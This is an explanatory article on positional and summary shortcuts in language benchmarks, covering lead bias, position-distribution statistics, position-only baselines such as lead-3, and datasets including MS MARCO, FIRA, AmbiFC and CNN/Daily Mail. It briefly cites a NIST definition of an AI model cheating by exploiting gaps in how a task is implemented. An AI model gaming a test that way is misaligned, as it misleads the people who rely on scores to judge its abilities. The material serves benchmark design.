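# Designing benchmarks that resist positional and summary shortcuts

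## What a shortcut is, and why openings, endings and abstracts invite one

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing computer systems. In artificial intelligence it usually consists of problems with known answers and a formula for scoring a system's answers. In many benchmarks for language software, a system receives a whole document, such as a news story, a research paper or a long report, and has to summarize it, answer questions about it or find the passage that answers a query. Sometimes the answers are in the first few sentences, the last few or the abstract, and a system can do well by looking only there. A high score is therefore not always a sign that the system can read a whole document, though people often take it as one.

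*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or ability, and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset contains the documents and the gold labels, which are the answers, sentences or passages that count as correct, such as a summary by a newspaper editor or a sentence marked by a hired reader. The evidence is the part of a document from which a reader could work out the correct answer. The metric produces the score. A score means little alone, so researchers also run a baseline, a simple method such as guessing at random or always returning the first sentence, to see how many points can be earned with little effort.

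A benchmark is always a proxy for what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A benchmark's construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which its score supports claims about the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers nevertheless tend to report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

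### The pattern, the model and the person

A shortcut is a rule that scores well on a benchmark without the ability its builders meant to measure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, add that such a rule fails once conditions change, and they illustrate this with a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned where the shapes were, not what they looked like. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location. More testing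 on pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network was using.

People use "shortcut" loosely for a pattern in the data, a model that has learned the pattern, and a person who deliberately exploits it.

Geirhos and colleagues call the pattern a shortcut opportunity, and it exists whether or not any system uses it. If the cows in a photo collection nearly always stand on grass, a system can detect cows by detecting grass. Similarly, returning the opening paragraph is a workable way to summarize when a benchmark's gold labels nearly always lie there. Collecting more of the same data does not help, since even a collection ten times larger from the same sources would contain the same pattern.

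A model may not have learned a pattern that is present in its data. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned the location rule from those stars and moons. To find out whether a particular model has learned a pattern, researchers have to break the pattern and see how the score changes. *Make Lead Bias in Your Favor* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which most news summarizers did significantly worse after the experimenters put a random sentence at the top of an article or shuffled its sentences. The shuffling result is weaker evidence, because shuffling would also trouble a reader who took no shortcut, while one stray sentence should not. Shortcuts can arise without anyone intending them, as with the laboratory rats Geirhos and colleagues describe, which seemed to distinguish subtle colors in a maze but were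 in fact smelling the paint.

Researchers can also use shortcuts deliberately. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) warns that researchers may overfit to a benchmark over time by building models that exploit artifacts of its data. But researchers can also use a known pattern openly. Zhu and colleagues trained summarizers on 21.4 million news articles to predict the first three sentences of each article from the rest, and they advertised the idea in their paper's title. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating by an AI model without reference to motive. Under its definition, a model cheats when it solves a task through a gap between what the task should measure and how the task's builders implemented it, and so undermines the measurement.

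If a rule that copies first sentences scores well on a benchmark, the benchmark has a problem, even if every current model uses the whole document. The score is not evidence that any particular model or researcher exploited the shortcut.

### Why writers put the main points in the same places

Position shortcuts are mostly a by-product of good writing. Journalists put the most important facts of a story first and the lesser details after, an arrangement they call the inverted pyramid. A reader can stop after two paragraphs and still know what happened. Poynter (2003), a journalism institute, calls it a myth that the form arose in the American Civil War because reporters who relied on the telegraph had to send the main news first. But it also quotes the scholar James Carey, who credited the telegraph with shaping the spare style of modern news.

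News articles put the main facts at the top, and people who write reference summaries include those facts, so the convention passes into the gold labels. Zhu and colleagues measured what share of the words in each article sentence also appeared in the human summary. In most of the news collections they examined, that share was highest at the beginning of the article. On two large collections, the first three sentences alone score higher as a summary than the output of many trained systems.

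Research papers concentrate their main points at both ends. In their survey *Automatic text summarization*, Aries, Zegour and Hidouci (2019) note that sentences from the introduction and conclusion of a scientific article carry more information about its subject than the others do. The abstract is even more concentrated, because authors have to state their essential ideas and findings there. A benchmark that leaves the abstract in place therefore includes a summary written by the people who know the paper best.

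The evidence for paragraphs is messier. Phyllis Baxendale examined 200 paragraphs in 1958 and found that the topic sentence came first in 85% of them and last in 7%. In 1974, Richard Braddock reported that only 13% of paragraphs by contemporary professional writers began with a topic sentence. In *Identifying Topics by Position* (1997), Lin and Hovy present these findings as a contradiction to resolve. Both may be right, since Baxendale studied technical literature and Braddock studied expository prose.

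In whole documents, too, the most useful position for a summary depends on genre. *Earlier Isn't Always Better* (Jung, Kang et al., 2019) compared summaries made from the first, middle and last sentences of documents in nine collections. First sentences did well on personal posts, books and two of the three news collections, but not on medical papers, meeting minutes or XSum, a news collection whose one-sentence summaries draw on several parts of the article. Last sentences were the better choice for film scripts. Benchmark builders therefore cannot assume that the shortcut is always in the opening.

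### From useful signal to fault

The researchers who first studied sentence position wanted to use it to index and extract text automatically. Baxendale's method for indexing technical literature by machine took the title plus the first and last sentence of each paragraph. Edmundson (1969), in *New Methods in Automatic Extracting*, used location as one of four signals for picking the sentences that best convey a document's substance. He gave the most weight to the first sentence of the first paragraph and the last sentence of the last. According to Lin and Hovy, location alone agreed with a human's choice of sentences about 53% of the time, against 40% for title words, in experiments with 200 training documents and 200 test documents.

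Lin and Hovy wanted a larger sample and a way to learn the best positions for each genre. They took 13,000 articles about computer products, averaging 71 sentences, each with three to eight topic keywords and a short human-written abstract. They ranked positions, such as "second paragraph, first sentence", by the average number of keywords mentioned in a sentence there. The title ranked first, followed by the opening sentences of the second and third paragraphs. The article's first sentence tied for eighth. They got nearly the same results on 2,907 further articles.

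Lin and Hovy then compared sentences from the best positions with the human abstracts, leaving out function words such as "the" and "of". When they extracted seven sentences, about a tenth of an average article, 38% of the extracted words also occurred in the abstract, and the extract contained 35% of the abstract's words. They called their results "rather astounding" for such a simple technique.

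The same numbers are a warning to anyone who wants to use those abstracts as a reading test. Once the ranking exists, the rule does not use the article's words to choose sentences, yet it still recovers about a third of the vocabulary of a human abstract. Lin and Hovy also saw where the rule would stop working. Their evaluation assumed that the abstract contains whatever is central to the text, and they cautioned that this does not help someone who wants to know whether the text bears on a topic chosen in advance.

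A news benchmark that favors openings can reasonably be defended as realistic, since real news puts the main facts first and Bean and colleagues advise builders to choose items that represent the task. This defense seems right if the claim is that a system summarizes news well, but not if the claim is that it can read a long document through, because a system that stopped early would get the same score. Many builders probably never make the choice consciously. When they use datasets that are readily at hand, their benchmarks also take on the habits of the people who wrote the texts. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks drew their items only from such datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part.

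We can therefore test any such benchmark by asking whether a system that skipped most of the document would score nearly as well as one that read it all. If it would, a high score does not prove that a system read the document, though the system may have done so.

### The tasks and the scores

What "nearly as well" means depends on the task and the metric. Suppose a 40-sentence news report begins "The bridge closed on Monday", and its 31st sentence mentions that inspectors found a cracked steel bearing near pier four. The report could serve in any of these tests:

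| Task | What the system returns | Example | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive summarization | Sentences copied from the document | The first sentence, unchanged | ROUGE |
| Abstractive summarization | A summary in new words | "Bearing damage shuts bridge" | ROUGE |
| Span question answering | A run of words from the document | Why did the bridge close? "cracked steel bearing" | F1 |
| Passage retrieval | Passages in order of relevance to a query | For "bridge bearing damage", the paragraph with sentence 31 ahead of one about traffic | nDCG |
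| Long-context test | An answer based on a very long input | The same question, with the report somewhere inside 500 pages of council records | Share of correct answers |

F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the system's words that are in the gold label, and recall is the share of the gold label's words that the system returned. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

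If the gold label is "cracked steel bearing" and the system returns "cracked steel bearing near pier four", three of its six words are correct, so precision is 0.5. Recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67.

ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, compares a summary with a human reference summary, and researchers often report it as an F1 value. Jung and colleagues use its three common versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "the bridge closed on Monday" and the summary is "on Monday the bridge closed". All five words match, so ROUGE-1 is 1. Three of the four word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.75. The longest common sequence is "the bridge closed", which has three of the five words, so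 ROUGE-L is 0.6.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) scores a ranked list. Each relevant passage adds its relevance grade divided by log₂(*r* + 1), where *r* is its rank, so lower-ranked passages add less. The total is then divided by the total for the best possible order. With a single relevant passage of grade 1, ranking it first gives a score of 1/log₂ 2 = 1, and ranking it third gives 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5.

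None of these formulas measures how a system arrived at its output. Suppose a program returns only the first sentence of every document. If the report's first sentence, "The bridge closed on Monday", is also the reference summary, the program gets a perfect ROUGE score. When asked why the bridge closed, it returns the same sentence, which shares no words with the correct answer, "cracked steel bearing", and gets an F1 of zero. Its score on a whole benchmark depends on how many items have their answers at the top of the document and how many have them further down, as at sentence 31, and both can be counted.

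## Measuring where in the documents the answers lie

That count gives the benchmark's position distribution, the share of gold labels or evidence that falls in each part of the documents. Researchers can calculate it from the dataset alone. They locate the evidence for each item, convert each location to a number, and compare the numbers with an even spread.

### Locating the evidence

The most direct method is to have people mark the evidence. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, for a fact-checking dataset later named AmbiFC. Its 10,987 claims come from yes-or-no questions people typed into a search engine, such as whether sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. Annotators read Wikipedia articles in pieces of fewer than 20 sentences and highlighted any sentence that would convince them a claim was true or false.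 Two annotators read each piece, and three more read it if it seemed to contain evidence.

These marks are less reliable further down the article. Thorne and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.522 for introductions but 0.361 overall. They attribute the difference to sparser information in later sections, which made it harder for annotators to find anything relevant.

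Marking is slow, so researchers often have a program search the document for the gold answer instead. Exact matching works when the answer is copied verbatim from the document. It fails if the person who wrote the answer paraphrased, or if the document has changed since. It can also skew the measured positions toward the start of the document if an answer occurs more than once and the program stops at the first match. Suppose a question about the bridge report asks when the inspectors arrived, the answer is "Monday", and the evidence is in sentence 33. The program will instead record sentence 1, "The bridge closed on Monday".

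Approximate matching tolerates small differences. Typically, a program slides a window along the document, counts the words that the window shares with the answer, and accepts the best window if the overlap is high enough. A lower threshold finds more answers but lets in more false matches, so someone has to check a sample by hand.

The choice of matching method matters when locating answers in MS MARCO, a large collection of queries from the Bing search engine. Its relevance labels were originally for short passages, and the web pages that contained those passages became a separate document collection. In *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022) had to match the passages to the pages to find where they lie. Exact matching was not enough, because the passages and pages dated from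 different times and some of the text had changed. With approximate matching, they located about 85% of the passages, and they inspected a sample of the matches.

They present this 85% as an improvement on the 32% matched in *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* by Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues (2020), but the two rates measure different things. The 85% is the share of passages that the later team could find inside a web page. The 32% is the share of answers, 176,013 in all, whose words the earlier team could find inside the corresponding passage. Answers are harder to match because MS MARCO's annotators wrote them in their own words.

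### Turning a location into a number

An absolute position is a count from the start of the document, in sentences, words or tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. A relative position is a fraction of the document's length. For sentence *i* of a document with *n* sentences, one convenient formula is

relative position = (*i* − 0.5) / *n*.

Subtracting 0.5 from the sentence number puts each sentence at its midpoint. In the 40-sentence bridge report, sentence 31 has a relative position of 30.5/40 = 0.76, which is in the eighth of ten equal parts. Sentence positions are too coarse for very short documents. A five-sentence document allows only the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so half of the ten parts stay empty whatever it contains. Counting in words instead of sentences mostly avoids this.

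When evidence runs over several sentences, a benchmark can record the position of its start or its end, and the two can give different results. The start is where a reader first meets the evidence, while the end is how far a system has to read to see all of it. If any one of several sentences would answer the question, the earliest is the relevant one because a system could stop there, but if the answer requires all of them, the last one matters.

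### Comparing the counts with an even spread

A hypothetical benchmark has 400 documents, each divided into ten equal parts and paired with one question whose answer lies in a single part. The answer is in the first part in 160 documents, the second in 40, each of the next seven in 20, and the last in 60. If the answers were spread evenly, each part would contain 40.

| Part | Answers | Share | Cumulative share | Cumulative share if even | Contribution to chi-squared |
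|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 360 |
| 2 | 40 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| 3 to 9 | 20 each | 5% each | 55% rising to 85% | 30% rising to 90% | 10 each |
| 10 | 60 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 10 |

A histogram of the second column would show a tall bar at the start, a low plateau, and a smaller bar at the end. The cumulative curve, which plots the fourth column, shows the share of questions a system could answer by reading only up to a given point. Half of the answers lie in the first fifth of the documents. If answers were spread evenly, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The actual curve is at most 30 percentage points above that line, and it falls slightly below it at the ninth part because the tenth contains so many answers.

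Entropy reduces the histogram to one number. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in part *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone would be about an answer's position if they knew only the histogram. It is zero if every answer is in the same part and reaches its maximum, log₂ *k*, if the answers are spread evenly over *k* parts. Here the first part contributes 0.53 bits, the second 0.33, the middle seven 1.51 together, and the last 0.41, for a total of 2.78 bits, compared with a maximum of log₂ 10 = 3.32 for ten parts. Since 2^2.78 is about 6.9, the answers are about as hard to place as if they were spread evenly over seven parts.

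The shortfall from the maximum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / (1/*k*)) = log₂ *k* − *H*.

For the 400 documents, *D* is 3.32 − 2.78 = 0.54 bits. This value depends on how many parts each document is divided into. With halves instead of tenths, the counts become 260 and 140, and the divergence falls to 0.07 bits. Comparisons between benchmarks therefore need to use the same number of parts.

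Pearson's chi-squared test addresses another question, whether chance could have produced the unevenness. It compares each observed count *O*ᵢ with the count *E*ᵢ that an even spread would lead one to expect:

χ² = Σ (*O*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ)² / *E*ᵢ.

The first part contributes (160 − 40)² / 40 = 360, and the ten contributions sum to 440. Because the total count is fixed, only nine of the ten counts are free to vary, so the test has 9 degrees of freedom. If the true spread were even, a value above 16.9 would occur only one time in twenty, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 440.

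Chi-squared grows with the size of the benchmark, so it is a poor measure of how bad a skew is. With the same shares and 4,000 documents, it would be 4,400, while the divergence would still be 0.54 bits. A benchmark of 100,000 items with 10.5% of answers in the first part and the rest evenly divided among the other nine has a chi-squared of about 28. That is statistically significant, but the divergence is 0.0002 bits, and the skew is too small to be of practical use. In small benchmarks, the divergence tends to overstate the skew. Even when the underlying distribution is uniform, a sample of 400 will have a divergence of about 0.016 bits on average, and a sample of 40 about ten times as much.

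The test also assumes that the items are independent, which is doubtful when many questions concern the same document. And neither entropy nor chi-squared accounts for the order of the parts. If part six had the 160 answers and part one had only 20, none of these statistics would change, though a system that read only openings would do much worse. The histogram and the cumulative curve would show the difference.

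### Holding document length fixed

Because real documents differ in length, counting answers by sentence number can make them look concentrated near the start even when they are spread evenly within documents of each length. If a benchmark has 100 documents of five sentences and 100 of twenty, each with one evenly placed answer, each of the first five sentence positions gets 20 answers from the short documents and 5 from the long ones. Positions 6 to 20 get only 5 each. The first five positions therefore hold 125 of the 200 answers, or 62.5%. Measuring position as a fraction of document length removes this skew.

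Relative position can also hide a real skew. If the answer is always the third sentence, its relative position is 0.5 in a five-sentence document and 0.125 in a twenty-sentence one. In a collection with many document lengths, a histogram of relative positions would spread out these answers and obscure the pattern. Final sentences show the opposite effect, clustering near 1 by relative position but scattering by absolute position. Which measure matters more depends on the shortcut. A system that reads only the first 512 tokens benefits from a skew in absolute position, while one that goes straight to the conclusion benefits from a skew in relative position.

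The safest approach is to compute both within groups of documents of similar length. *PosIR*, a retrieval benchmark, does this by grouping queries by the length of the relevant document. Pooling documents of different lengths can produce a histogram that looks flat only because answers come late in the short documents and early in the long ones.

If a benchmark has too few documents for separate groups, researchers can correct the expected counts. For each document, they work out what fraction of its text falls in a given interval, such as the first 500 words, and add up these fractions over all documents. The sum is the number of answers expected in that interval if answers were spread evenly within every document. For the mixture of short and long documents, this gives 25 expected answers for sentence 1 and 5 for sentence 20, exactly the counts observed, so chi-squared is zero.

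### Position distributions in real benchmarks

Boytsov and colleagues wanted to know why models that rank long documents did little better on MS MARCO when they saw more than the opening. They divided the documents into chunks of 477 tokens, the space left in a common 512-token limit after 32 tokens for the query and three special tokens. They did the same for FIRA, a dataset Hofstätter and colleagues introduced in 2020, for which people marked the relevant parts of web pages by hand.

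| Chunk | MS MARCO passages starting here | FIRA passages starting here | MS MARCO passages ending here | FIRA passages ending here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 83.8% | 71.0% | 76.4% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 9.9% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Later | 1.3% | 1.8% | 5.1% | 2.1% |

About 86% of relevant MS MARCO passages start in the first 477 tokens of the page, but only 71% also end there. A system that cut the page at that point would lose the endings of about 15% of the relevant passages.

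The passages that the team could not match might start elsewhere in their documents. The true share of MS MARCO passages that start in the first chunk would be about 73% if all the unmatched ones started later, and 88% if they all started inside it, so even in the worst case most passages start there. With a match rate of 32%, the range would be 27% to 95%. Boytsov and colleagues think the missing passages are unlikely to change the picture, because the revised pages were probably organized like the old ones.

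It is harder to say how far this is from an even spread, because that depends on the lengths of the pages. MS MARCO pages average about 1,400 tokens. If every page were that long, an even spread would put about 34% of passages in the first chunk. But if half had 400 tokens and half had 2,400, the average would be the same and the expected share would be 60%, since a 400-token page lies entirely within the first chunk. The 86% still looks like a real skew, though a smaller one than if the expected share were 34%.

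The 84% in FIRA is reassuring because it comes from human annotations rather than text matching. But it is not fully independent evidence, because FIRA's queries and pages come from the same source as MS MARCO's. FIRA's annotators also saw at most the first 30 snippets of a page, or roughly 4,000 words, so any relevant text beyond that point is missing.

Hofstätter and colleagues drew a milder conclusion from the FIRA annotations. They found more relevant text at the beginnings of documents, but also a good deal further down, and called the distribution "not very strongly skewed". The two teams probably differ partly because they counted different things. Hofstätter and colleagues appear to have plotted how often a snippet at each position was relevant, while Boytsov and colleagues reported where the relevant passages fell. If few documents are long enough to have a twentieth snippet, those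 snippets add little to the total number of relevant passages, even if a tenth of them are relevant.

Other collections show the same early skew as MS MARCO. In *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, the published version of their study, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2025) report it in four collections of long documents and in six from BEIR, a suite of retrieval tests that researchers usually think of as having short documents.

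Fact-checking datasets are usually compared with FEVER, which has about 185,000 claims that annotators wrote themselves and checked against the introductions of Wikipedia articles. The first sentence was evidence for 41% of FEVER's claims. In AmbiFC, which covers whole articles and counts sentences from the start of each section, the first sentence was enough in a quarter of cases. Thorne and colleagues also found that the first ten sentences were enough for about 80% of claims in both datasets. For AmbiFC, the 80% figure is weak evidence about skew, because its sections average only about ten sentences. The first-sentence figure is better evidence, because if each section had one evidence sentence and its position were random, the first sentence would be enough in closer to a tenth of cases. Sections with several evidence sentences would raise that share.

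In *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) compared where answers fall within short passages in MS MARCO and SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They located each answer by matching its words to those of its passage, and dropped MS MARCO answers that they could not match directly. MS MARCO's answers were heavily concentrated near the beginnings of passages, while SQuAD's were spread almost evenly. In MS MARCO, then, relevant passages tend to be near the tops of pages, and answers near the tops of those passages.

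### Where the skew comes from

The contrast with SQuAD may come from how annotators built the two datasets. MS MARCO's annotators had a question and ten candidate paragraphs, and Hofstätter and colleagues suggest that this favored paragraphs with early answers. An annotator in a hurry might read the first line of each paragraph and move on if the answer was not there. SQuAD's annotators wrote questions about a single passage, so they had no reason to skim.

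The 2020 study had already tested this explanation with FIRA. In it, 87 computer science students judged about 24,200 snippets of up to 130 words each, taken from 1,990 documents. They saw the snippets one at a time, in random order, and highlighted the relevant words. Half of the time, the software swapped the two halves of the snippet before showing it. If the students had favored whatever was at the top of the screen, the swap would have shifted their highlights toward the second half of the original snippet.

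The highlights did not favor the beginning, with or without the swap. The students selected 31% of the words on average, so this was not because they highlighted everything. They highlighted less at both edges of what they saw, and the team suspects that the text there lacked context. Showing one snippet at a time therefore seems to remove the skew within snippets, which supports the idea that MS MARCO's list encouraged skimming. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two datasets pair different queries and passages, and the MS MARCO figures include only answers that the team could locate.

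Random order did not remove the skew across whole documents. FIRA's students never saw a whole page, so they could not have favored the top by reading downward. Hofstätter and colleagues attribute the remaining skew to how people write documents and to the broad questions in the dataset. An introduction may well answer a question about what a spruce looks like, whereas the answer to a question about the diseases of one species is probably further down. Earlier annotators may also have contributed to the skew, because FIRA includes only documents that expert judges had already rated highly relevant. If those judges read from the top and gave up early, they would have missed documents with late answers.

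Genre matters here, as it does in news and research papers, because a Wikipedia article usually opens by saying what its subject is. FEVER also drew its evidence only from introductions. These two facts may explain much of the gap between 41% in FEVER and a quarter in AmbiFC, but the datasets also differ in who wrote the claims and how annotators saw the articles. AmbiFC's annotators received the pieces of each article in random order, to stop them from picking evidence from the top.

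Document length affects where evidence falls, because only longer documents have late positions. In AmbiFC, the median claim comes with 48 sentences of text, and only a tenth of claims come with more than 124. Even if a benchmark builder drew sentences at random from every article, far more evidence would be at position 1 than at position 125.

Answers can cluster near the start of documents even when the builder treats every sentence alike. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, built a dataset called Wiki2023+ from the summary sections of Wikipedia articles. They had a language model write questions from each sentence separately, so it could not favor the top of the article. The answers in their test set about films were still concentrated toward the beginning, and so few came from later sentences that the team grouped all positions after the fifth together. Much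 of this is probably because the summaries vary in length and the shorter ones have no later sentences. Opening sentences may also contain more facts to ask about, and the team may have filtered out more bad questions from some positions than from others.

### Whether position gives away the label

Even when the evidence is well spread, position can help a system guess among a few labels if some positions mostly carry one label. AmbiFC labels each section as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. Of the 9,895 introductory sections, 47% are supporting, 24% refuting and 29% neutral, compared with 26%, 12% and 62% of all sections in the training set.

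Thorne and colleagues measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as well, but with the dataset's overall label shares in place of a uniform spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of label *i* at one position and *q*ᵢ is its share overall, the formula becomes

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

For the introductions, the divergence is about 0.3 bits. It also rises in later sections, where neutral labels increasingly dominate. Within sections, the label shares are stable from the second sentence through the twentieth, and later sentences are mostly neutral.

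Knowing which sections are introductions gives a guesser a modest advantage. Always answering "neutral" would be right on about 62% of AmbiFC's 62,999 sections. Switching to "supporting" for introductions would gain 4,632 correct answers and lose 2,918, a net improvement of 2.7 percentage points. Supporting sections outnumber refuting ones by about two to one in both the introductions and the whole dataset, so position helps predict whether a section contains evidence but hardly helps predict which way the evidence points. Position would therefore be almost useless if the task left out neutral sections and asked only whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim.

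## Baselines that choose text by position alone

A position-only baseline is any rule or trained model that chooses sentences by their position, without access to their words. Its score shows how many points a system could get by exploiting where a benchmark's answers lie, which the distribution of answer positions doesn't show by itself. If the baseline scores nearly as well as a system that receives the full text, the benchmark offers little evidence that the system used the words to choose its answers.

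### The rules and what they score

The most common rule returns the first *k* sentences or parts of every document. Summarization researchers call this a lead baseline; lead-3, for example, returns the first three sentences. Other rules return the last *k*, the middle *k*, some from each end, or *k* at random. The table shows how these rules would do on the hypothetical benchmark of 400 documents if each rule could return two of each document's ten parts.

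| Rule | Parts returned | Answers found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random two | Any two | 80 on average | 20% |
| First two | 1 and 2 | 200 | 50% |
| Last two | 9 and 10 | 80 | 20% |
| Middle two | 5 and 6 | 40 | 10% |
| First plus last | 1 and 10 | 220 | 55% |

If *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in part *j*, a rule that always returns the same set of parts *S* has the score

score(*S*) = Σ *p*ⱼ, summed over the parts *j* in *S*.

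The best fixed set of *k* parts is therefore the *k* parts with the largest shares, since swapping any of them for a part with a smaller share would lower the sum. Here the two largest shares are 40% and 15%, so the first and last parts are the best fixed pair. Choosing *k* of the *m* parts at random scores *k*/*m* on average, however skewed the answers are, because each part has a *k*/*m* chance of being chosen.

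The formula assumes that each answer lies in a single part and that returning this part earns full credit, which fits passage retrieval. In question answering, 55% would be the share of questions whose answers lie in those two parts, and a system would still have to find each answer there. The formula does not work for summaries, because two sentences that repeat the same facts earn less together than the sum of their separate scores. Researchers have to score each set of sentences directly.

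A baseline that returns far more or less text than the references contain will look weaker than it should. *k* does not have to count sentences. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) lists leads of 75 characters, eight words, and a fixed percentage of the source. The eight-word lead suits a headline dataset whose reference headlines average eight words.

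The best fixed set should be chosen on one set of documents and scored on another, because choosing and scoring it on the same questions inflates its score. Suppose the answers in a benchmark were spread evenly over ten parts, so that any fixed pair would score 20% on new documents. In a sample of 40 questions, the two parts that happened to hold the most answers would hold about a third of them on average. Anyone who picked that pair and scored it on the same 40 questions would report a shortcut that does not exist. With 400 questions, the inflated score would still be about 24%. A plain lead baseline avoids this problem as long as nobody tunes *k* to the test questions.

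A fixed set of position rules can also miss a pattern that depends on document length. If half of the documents are short memos with the answer in the first part, and half are long reports with the answer in the last part, a rule that always returns the same part scores at most 50%. A classifier that receives only each part's position and the document's length could score 100% by learning to choose the first part of short documents and the last part of long ones. Because it has more to learn than a fixed rule, it needs more training documents, and it must also be tested on separate documents.

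### Lead-3 on CNN/Daily Mail

News summarization is the best-known case of a position-only rule performing about as well as systems that use an article's content. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs about 312,000 online news articles, averaging 39 sentences each, with summaries of three or four sentences. In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) trained a neural network called a pointer-generator to write these summaries, either generating each word from its vocabulary or copying it from the article. They then added a mechanism called coverage, which tracks the parts of the article the network has already attended to, to reduce repetition.

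The table gives their results out of 100. The METEOR metric also gives credit for synonyms, paraphrases and words with the same stem.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic neural network | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 13.20 |
| Pointer-generator | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 | 16.65 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 18.72 |
| Lead-3 | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 | 22.21 |

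The additions improved the network by about eight points on ROUGE-1, making it the best system of its kind at the time, but it still scored below lead-3, a rule that ignores the words. The 95% confidence intervals on the ROUGE scores were at most 0.25 points either way, so lead-3's margin of 0.8 on ROUGE-1 is probably real, while its margin of 0.2 on ROUGE-L could be chance. An earlier network that selected whole sentences was tested on a version of the data with codes in place of names. It scored 0.4 points above lead-3 on ROUGE-1 and 0.2 points below it on ROUGE-L.

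See and colleagues also found that their system scored significantly higher when it received only the first 400 tokens of each article, about 20 sentences, than when it received 800. The articles average 781 tokens, so the shorter limit removed roughly the second half of a typical story. The researchers took this as a sign that the important information comes early. The result may also reflect the difficulty that networks of that period had with long inputs, in which case extra text could lower the score even if it contained useful information.

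Later systems passed lead-3, but not by much. *SummEval* (2020) rescored the outputs of 23 models released between 2017 and 2019. Seven of them scored below lead-3's ROUGE-1 of 39.94. The highest score was 44.79, from T5, a large model already trained on a vast amount of other text. In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, Pang and He (2020) trained BART, another such model, in a new way and reached 45.40, against 40.42 for lead-3.

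Lead-3's score varies between these experiments because researchers prepare the text differently. It was 1.1 points lower when names were replaced with codes, a difference larger than the margin by which some systems beat lead-3. Comparisons with lead-3 are therefore meaningful only if both scores come from the same version of the data and the same scoring program.

Lead-3 remains hard to beat on some newer datasets. In *Naver-News-KO*, Kim (2026) tested it on a Korean collection of 27,400 articles, where it scored 55.1 ROUGE-1. Two models trained on the collection scored 56.6 and 55.3. Kim ran each model only once, and cautions that the better model's 1.5-point advantage over lead-3 may be no larger than the variation between training runs. About 17% of the test articles also had titles nearly identical to titles in the training set, which could have helped the trained models but not lead-3.

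### The same rule on XSum

On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the lead is a poor summary. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018) introduced the collection as one that favors copying less than earlier news datasets. About 36% of the distinct words in its summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. A lead baseline has a ROUGE-1 of 16.30. Even an oracle that picks the article text that best matches the reference summary reaches 29.79, according to *What is this Article about?* (2019), an extended study of XSum.

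A strong model can score about the same on two datasets but beat the lead baseline, which copies an article's opening, by very different margins. Pang and He's system had a ROUGE-1 of 45.40 on CNN/Daily Mail and 45.75 on XSum, but it was 5 points above the lead baseline on CNN/Daily Mail and 29 points above it on XSum. Copying the opening therefore can't account for nearly two thirds of the XSum score. This does not prove that the model read whole articles, since it could have rewritten early material in the style of a BBC summary.

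### First, middle and last sentences in other genres

Jung and colleagues scored the first, middle and last sentences in nine collections, along with a random choice and an oracle that picked the sentences with the best ROUGE-L score. Each position rule selected as many sentences as the document's reference summary had. The table gives the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L for six of the collections.

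| Collection | First | Middle | Last | Random | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 30.7 | 21.5 | 16.4 | 19.1 | 42.8 |
| XSum | 9.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 19.6 |
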